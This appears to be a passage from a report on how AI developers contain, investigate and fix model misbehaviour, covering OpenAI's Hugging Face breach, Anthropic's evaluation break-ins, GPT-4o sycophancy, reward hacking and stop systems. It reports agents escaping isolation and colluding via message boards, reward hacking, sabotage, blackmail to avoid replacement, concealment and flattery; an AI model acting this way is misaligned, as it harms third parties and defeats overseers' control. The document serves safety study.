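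OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the kind of figures that the July account lacks, though for a different model. In one test, the model meets a warning or a restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra on it. The company also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its reviewing system flagged about half as many of the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as it had for Sol. Readers could judge for themselves whether the long-running model was ready to return if they had figures like these for it.

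### Six steps

OpenAI doesn't number the stages of its work, but the case suggests a sequence of six:

1. Contain: stop the harm, even if nobody understands it yet. OpenAI withdrew the model.
2. Reproduce: make the failure happen again in a safe setting, where staff can study it and count it. OpenAI built evaluations from the incidents.
3. Explain: find out what produces the failure. OpenAI found that its models lost track of instructions in long sessions.
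4. Fix: change the model, the software around it, or both. OpenAI trained the model's memory and added the monitor.
5. Test: check the fix against the original failure and others like it. OpenAI replayed old situations.
6. Restore: bring the system back in stages, keeping a way to stop it again. OpenAI began with limited access.

An alert achieves little if nobody stops the model. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the internet without authorisation during training. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run then continued for about two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and there was confusion when it didn't.

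The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, the central system OpenAI now has for stopping models. Before a model produces a response, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision, and if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. The 35 seconds don't include the time people spend deciding, which could easily be longer, although a monitoring model can also order a stop without waiting for them.

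Teams often have to return to an earlier step. Anthropic did so several times when it investigated how its models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its first search found three incidents but missed a set of records, and in August staff came across a fourth incident while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

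Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers later reran the models from chosen points in the records, changing the evidence the models saw. They concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Better isolation of the tests would have been enough if the cause were purely operational, but the revised explanation meant that Anthropic had to work on training as well.

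Although Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, it added new evaluations, including an exercise with no permitted solution, and found that more training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, so the team still had work to do. Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world.

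Testing can be more informative than it was in OpenAI's July account. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken in. This is a useful measure of how much warning staff would have had, though a replay can only cover a failure that someone has already seen.

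Restoring a model can start the sequence again, because wider use may reveal another failure. A developer can take some of the steps before anything goes wrong. By September 2026, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. For the long-running model, OpenAI had written the relevant tests only after the model misbehaved.

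### Comparing the measures

The table compares seven measures a team can use. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where the developer controls access to the model.

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Side effects | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to days | Easy | The model may become overcautious or neglect other instructions | The underlying tendency, and any product without the new instruction |
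| Input and output filters | Hours for an existing filter, weeks for a new one | Easy | Computing costs, delays and false alarms | The underlying tendency, and harms the filter doesn't recognise |
| Restricted access | Minutes to hours | Easy | Legitimate users lose out, and staff see less of how the model behaves | The model's behaviour with the remaining users |
| Rollback | Hours to days, plus time to redo lost training | Easy if the developer keeps the newer version | Good changes disappear along with the bad one | Faults in the earlier version, and whatever caused the new one |
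| Repaired training tasks | Days for one task, weeks for a large collection | Easy for the tasks, but not for what a model learns from them | Delays, and possibly new loopholes | Models that have already trained on the flawed tasks |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Possible only by going back to a saved version | Unrelated behaviour may change | Causes the team hasn't found, and older models still in use |
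| Full pause | Seconds to hours | Easy technically, though a careful restart takes time | Useful work stops, including safety research | The fault itself |

A new instruction is often the first thing to try. OpenAI tested models with and without a policy on when to ask the user before acting, using workplace tasks it had made deliberately confusing. The policy cut the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, but Sol with the policy still did worse than Astra without it. A team can therefore use an instruction to reduce harm while it works on the model's training.

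Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in the tests that led to the break-ins, and Anthropic thinks this may have encouraged its models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

Filters can act much faster than people. The automatic detection that Anthropic added to its tests in August 2026 blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power needed for monitoring on this scale at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. During training, a model may learn to evade the filter without giving up the bad behaviour, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding evasion.

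Restarting after a full pause is usually slower than stopping. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, and in mid-August many jobs involving Astra were still on hold until better protections were in place. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which was sensible because researchers may need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it.

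### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic was training its Mythos Preview model with RL when staff noticed signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some of its RL environments did mention one, and the model had carried the habit over to the others. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers.

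Anthropic rolled the model back three days, to a saved version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the RL environments before continuing. If the environments had stayed the same, the model would probably have learned the habits again, because the tasks would have kept rewarding them.

The rollback lost little work because staff noticed the problem early and had a good version to return to. By contrast, Anthropic didn't detect an earlier model's tendency to reward hack, in Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. Rolling back later in training discards more work. A rollback is also less useful if nobody knows when the fault began, because the saved version may already have it.

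By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them and deal with their faults. Automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Staff also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model partly for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

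In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software that runs the environments and the process for reviewing them, while each environment's makers tested and repaired it. Every environment had to meet a common specification, and repaired ones needed new approval before they could enter another training run. Anthropic flagged over 10% of production environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings, and put them back only after repair.

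A rollback would not have helped much, because the faults were spread across the environments and the company was still adding new environments. The freeze gave staff a fixed collection to work through. It could not change what models had already learned from the flawed environments, and it delayed improvements to the sound ones.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a simple check would probably have caught the chain-of-thought problem. It puts the share of affected environments at 8% and suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives. If 8% of the samples had the fault, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, acknowledges that the inspector would have to know what to look for, and it describes its account of what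 happened inside Anthropic as speculation. But the calculation seems sound, and a developer can check a random sample of its own training data without a new theory of misalignment.

Anthropic suspects that its work on these environments prevented worse incidents, and an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments gives this some support. It also accepts that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the break-ins. The automated review missed some of these flaws. It flagged others, but the people checking its results dismissed them as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. At the end of August, Anthropic was tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

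## Why are early signs missed or misread?

Two failures at OpenAI had worse consequences than Anthropic's dismissal of warnings about its training tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, although some of its testers had thought the model seemed off. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, more than six weeks after a team at OpenAI noticed related behavior in agents.

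### The GPT‑4o update

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. Each had seemed beneficial when OpenAI looked at it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour answers that agree with them. In May 2025 OpenAI said its early view was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

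OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that people in this trial preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off.

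Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times's findings, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the team named the problem, managers overruled a specific warning. If the testers were only vaguely uneasy, the process failed earlier, because nobody turned their concern into something the company could measure. Staff could have done that without much difficulty by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how often each version praised them.

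OpenAI released an update that had done well on tests and with users, even though a few expert testers had doubts they couldn't quantify. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and a more flattering model would probably have done well on that too, so the good result was weak evidence against the testers' suspicions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night staff quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

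In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. It described them three days later, together with new rules for releases:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if user metrics look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely.
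- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The rule on blocking launches is the most important, because under it the testers' doubts alone could have stopped the update. The rule doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Testers often disagree about style, so a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little.

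### Before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an unreleased research model and on GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose hacking ability OpenAI was measuring. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately were exchanging information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
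- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service and took it down. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over it.

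The responders treated the July incident as a security fault. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerability they had found and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had internet access and a new message board.

OpenAI also misread the first news of the breach. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity inside its network. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) puts the delay between the breach and its discovery at a week.

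OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary published the same day, uses "should" instead. "Should" fits the events of 27 June better, because staff knew by then that agents in a supposedly isolated test were communicating and moving through the network. Fortune (2026) lists the decision to continue among the questions that OpenAI's account leaves open.

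### The factors OpenAI named

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. One agent, for instance, hesitated over an unauthorised step but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, though others refused to take part.

The agents' persistence was linked to the choice of tasks. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products do, to find the limit of their abilities.

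Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. They were most frequent when a tool was missing or broken. In some cases the model finished its task by probing and received a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as evidence that the company may have inadvertently taught the model some of what it later did.

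OpenAI also ran its internal tests without the protections it gives customers, which include a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, classifiers, and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models working on ExploitGym compromise computer systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software.

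That is a large effect for measures OpenAI already had, though the technical report describes similar experiments as preliminary. The rate of misbehavior left after a hundredfold drop depends on the starting rate. If 20% of agents misbehaved without the protections, 0.2% still would with them. Even that rate might not be safe in a large test, because one agent that leaves a useful message can draw in others.

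OpenAI had a reason to remove some protections. A classifier that blocks hacking would make a test of hacking ability useless, and a strict system prompt might lower the score. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software that only watches and alerts staff needn't affect the result. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work with agents, but not in these evaluations. It believes its current monitoring would have raised an alarm in time.

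### How the warnings got lost

In both cases, OpenAI had no category that matched what staff were seeing. In 2025, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Flattery looked like a matter of tone, and the team responsible for tone could object to a launch but had no established power to stop it. In 2026, the July responders found unauthorised accounts and a software weakness, as they might in an ordinary break-in. The usual response is to shut the intruder out and close the route. But here the intruder was the company's own models, and OpenAI restarted cybersecurity evaluations two days later. It has since acknowledged that the behaviour of agents does "not always fit neatly" into its categories of safety and security incidents.

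A warning can also look harmless when people put it in the wrong category. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Staff expect a hacking test to set off security tools, so tracing the suspicious network activity to one may have reassured them when it should have worried them.

Something similar happened outside the company. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows that OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam, which was reasonable for someone with no reason to suspect that AI agents were leaving each other messages. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, then stopped on 22 June. Willison guesses that OpenAI shut them down. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI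 knew of the episode, and that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet. If Willison is right, somebody at OpenAI stopped the agents' use of one improvised message board five days before on-call staff allowed an evaluation that involved another to continue.

Different people also held different parts of the evidence. In 2025, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The team that noticed the message board in May 2026 did not know that an attack would follow. The leaders of the July response were dealing with a damaged service and did not know about the board or its significance. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said so publicly, adding that his investigators' thesis at the time was "wildly different" from what the company later learned. When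 WIRED asked why the staff who did know hadn't told him, the company's spokesperson didn't explain.

An early sign could be missed without anyone hiding it. A researcher who sees an agent leave a note in an odd place may consider it a curiosity to look into when there is time, while a security engineer would want to know about it the same day. Unless the company has told researchers which observations to pass on, they have to guess what security engineers would find important.

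Reassuring numbers made the signs easier to discount, as the user metrics did in the GPT‑4o case. For the research model, OpenAI found afterwards that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat during a training run, while serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Anyone watching only the overall rate would have missed the increase. Rewards could also mislead, because an agent that copied a hidden answer earned full marks and the training record showed a success.

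Finally, OpenAI treated only the symptom. The July rebuild erased the message board as a side effect of fixing the software, but the models still tended to make another one. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. OpenAI could have tested that belief by restarting a few evaluations under close watch before resuming the rest. The agents found a new way out in about a day, so even a short trial might have exposed the mistake.

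The GPT‑4o rollback had a milder version of this flaw. According to The Decoder, the restored version dated from March 2025 and had problems with sycophancy too. That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails about ChatGPT. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The rollback removed what the April update had added, but whatever caused those emails may already have been in the version it restored. OpenAI did at least treat the rollback as a first step, and promised changes to training as well.

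All of these signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Large AI companies see odd behaviour constantly, and most of it leads nowhere. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine, so nobody outside the company can judge how much their unease should have counted in April 2025. The difficulty of telling which signs matter is a reasonable defence of the GPT‑4o decision, but a poor one for the decision in June 2026, when the test's safety depended on keeping the agents isolated and staff had direct evidence that they weren't.

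The 2025 rules wouldn't have helped much in 2026, because they applied to launches. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a worried employee would have had no launch to block.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI began adding a procedure for misalignment to its plan for safety incidents. The procedure will set out which behaviours staff must report, how severe each one is, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the listed behaviours, so a sighting like the one in May should now reach people with the power to act.

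OpenAI has also connected its monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If the people it pages can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. This default suits unfamiliar failures, because people can rarely explain them in half an hour.

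OpenAI's accounts of the rule don't include a false alarm rate, but invented figures can illustrate the possible effect of false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a week, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest. Staff would receive about 100 false pages and nine real ones each week. If each false page took the full half hour, staff would spend about 50 hours on them, and if they couldn't settle a fifth of them in time, they would stop about 20 harmless runs.

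Accepting some needless stops may still be worthwhile, because staff can usually restart an evaluation and lose only a few hours. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack lasted 336 hours. Even if it had affected only one run, it would have lost as much time as 168 needless two-hour stops. Stopping is harder to justify for a big training run, where it leaves thousands of expensive chips idle.

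More seriously, staff who get 11 false pages for every real one may start to dismiss alerts after a glance, and the rule would then lead to the kind of failure it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI could require written evidence for calling an alert false, or have a second person check a sample of the dismissals. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down the most severe cases without waiting for a person. That would remove hesitation but make the false-alarm rate matter even more.

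The rule had an early test on 20 September, when staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run in which a model had reached the internet. If the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, that was five times the limit. OpenAI then paused training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

The rule also depends on the monitor rating an alert's severity correctly. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases of outside access that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Sometimes the agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted, and this counted as a sign that the attempt had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services.

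Other events led to no prompt response. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government a month later. A time limit that starts when someone is paged can't shorten a delay like that.

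## How do researchers find the cause of an unfamiliar failure?

Stopping a run gives a developer time, but the developer needs an idea of why the model misbehaved before restarting the run. Otherwise, the developer may fix only a symptom, as OpenAI did in July 2026 before the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers can sometimes find the cause in training records, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to one reward signal. More often, several things in training changed at once, and repeating months of training to test each change is impractical. Researchers then try to reproduce the failure in a model they can experiment on.

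### Model organisms

AI researchers test a suspected cause by building model organisms, which let them control a model's training much as biologists studying a disease control what lab mice eat, breathe and inherit. They include the suspected cause in the training of one copy of a model, leave it out of another's, and give both copies the same tests. If only the first misbehaves, the suspected cause was sufficient to produce the fault under those conditions. The researchers can then try remedies without experimenting on a model that has millions of users.

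Showing that something can cause a failure doesn't show that it caused the one observed. If a fire investigator burns down a test house with faulty wiring, that shows wiring can start such a fire, but the fire under investigation may have had another cause. Researchers also need evidence that the suspected cause was present in the training run that produced the failure, in an amount comparable to what they used in their experiment. It also helps if removing the cause makes the failure disappear.

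Model organisms also let researchers test their methods for finding causes on a case where the cause is already known. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a version that anyone can practise on. Real investigations are harder, because nobody knows in advance whether there is a single hidden cause to find.

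### From cheating on code to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a model organism to test whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks gets worse in other ways. They trained a pretrained model on more text, 1% of which was invented papers, blog posts and other documents about ways to make a coding test report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on environments used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing ones vulnerable to those tricks. They never trained or told the model to deceive or harm anyone.

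The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When it did, its scores rose sharply on every misalignment evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. In another test, the researchers had it work as a coding agent on their own study's software, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it attempted sabotage in 12% of trials.

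When the researchers prevented the model from reward hacking, the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. This suggests that the cheating itself caused the misbehaviour, since the invented documents alone were not enough to produce it. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests produced a model that behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent, so the repair could look better than it was. Safety training on more varied situations worked better.

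The invented documents make it harder to apply the result to released models, which have to discover such tricks or pick them up from ordinary text. The effect might also have been specific to Anthropic's models and tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found part of the effect, so it doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's setup.

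### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy that sounds perverse, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. The developer adds a line to the training prompt saying, for example, that the only aim of this task is to make the tests pass.
2. The model cheats, and the algorithm rewards it as before.
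3. Because the prompt allowed the cheating, the model can earn the reward by doing as it was told. The update has less reason to turn it into a model that breaks rules generally.
4. The developer leaves the line out when people use the model, so the habit is less likely to appear or to spread to other behaviour.

Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated the principle in 2025 with a harmless example. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, the model could learn to give the training answers with less change to its general choice of language.

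In Anthropic's experiment, adding a single line reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This remedy is also evidence about the cause. The line changed what the cheating meant but left the cheating and the reward the same, so the harm seems to come largely from what the model learns about itself or its situation when it cheats against its developer's wishes.

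The same figures show the main limitation, which is that a model that cheats without becoming malicious is still not much help to a customer who wants working software. Wording similar to the training instruction may also bring the habit back, because the model learned the two together. Anthropic adopted the technique for Claude as a backstop in case its other measures missed some reward hacking, and it still had to freeze its RL environments for repairs the following spring.

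### Eighty flawed environments

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026, after the break-ins, by training a large model on 80 flawed tasks. All were real RL environments that a model had exploited in an earlier training run or that reviewers had found exploitable.

The resulting model pursued high scores even when this meant doing harm. In simulations, it attacked systems inside and outside the company, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons because a grader would reward it. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

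In September the company added results from a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error range of about 26% to 52%. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack.

The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this behaviour, but the share of flawed environments in the training was very large. Anthropic flagged only about a tenth of its production environments during its April freeze, for faults of all kinds. Training several models with different shares of flawed tasks would show more about ordinary training. Researchers could also train a model for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, since any extra training might change a model's behaviour.

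The experiment may also have produced a different fault from the one Anthropic most needed to explain. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of Anthropic's own incidents, was one of the eight models that never attacked in the simulation. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

### The blackmail case

The blackmail case began with a 2025 study in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as agents with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs of one version. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure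 doesn't estimate how often blackmail would happen in an office.

At least four explanations could fit. The model might have had something like a goal of staying in operation. It might have been continuing a familiar story. Its training text includes much fiction about machines that resist being switched off, and a secret affair discovered just before a shutdown reads like a plot. Its safety training might have covered conversations well but agentic work poorly. Or it might have recognised that it was being tested and done what the testers seemed to expect.

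When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models stopped misbehaving. This shows that the situation mattered, but the first three explanations all predict that result. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. This difference counts against the idea that it was playing along, if its stated conclusions can be trusted.

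In May 2026 Anthropic reported that teaching its models why some behaviour is wrong had worked better than training them on examples of good behaviour alone. Examples may teach a model only to avoid blackmail when it reads a compromising email, while the reasons against blackmail can carry over to situations with no email. The result fits the explanation that safety training had covered agents poorly. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because good reasons could also override a goal of self-preservation or a habit learned from fiction.

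Several later Claude models scored zero, the best possible result, on the original test. Anthropic warned that this did not guarantee good behaviour in other situations, and that the models might have been exposed to the test beforehand. The scenario was famous by then and may have appeared in their pretraining data.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* covers other simulated situations, in which models sabotage code, help with fraud, falsify labels for a monitoring system and coach whistleblowers. In one scenario, according to Exame, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. The researchers picked scenarios that produced failures and ran each only 20 times per model, so they caution against using the results to rank models. They also distinguish helping a user do harm from acting against the user's instructions,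 because the two need different fixes.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Researchers had a real failure to explain after Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access. In each incident, a model taking a cybersecurity test gained access to systems belonging to third parties unconnected to the test. The same external partner built the tests for all four. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

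Anthropic's account changed over the summer. In its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company mainly blamed operational failures and was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped when it realised its target was real. By 31 August Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it conceded that it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

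Between these accounts, Anthropic also sent a letter to Congress. In criticisms reproduced by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. He says Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin and, by thezvi's account, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

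The letter's narrow claim about goals may still be right. The September assessment found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond completing its task. But a model can be misaligned without a goal of its own, and these models acted against their developer's wishes for hours. A member of Congress who read the letter could easily have concluded that repairing the test would be enough.

### What the replays showed

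The September assessment called the two alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident had clearly stated this about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognise the signs, but during the task it explained them away or ignored them.

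Researchers also paused replays of the incident to ask the model whether its actions might affect anyone in the real world. It acknowledged this possibility in almost 90% of its answers shortly after settling on its plan, but hardly ever by the time it carried the plan out. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that the operators wouldn't see its answer, compared with 13% otherwise.

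In the most revealing experiment, researchers added signs at one decision point that the system was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the system might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. If it had been acting on a mistaken belief that the system wasn't real, correcting that belief should have made more difference. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from taking its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

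These experiments have weaknesses. A replay that starts halfway through contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic also relied on other AI models to classify most of the results. Two tools meant to read a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

The other three incidents looked different from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. SC Media reports that it reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. This model's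 decision to stop had reassured Anthropic in July, but in most replays the model carried on attacking.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, then tried eight times to quit. Another configuration error stopped it from quitting, and it attacked an outside system only after that. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, describes this model as fundamentally confused about what was happening. That seems a fair reading of this incident, though it fits Mythos 5 less well.

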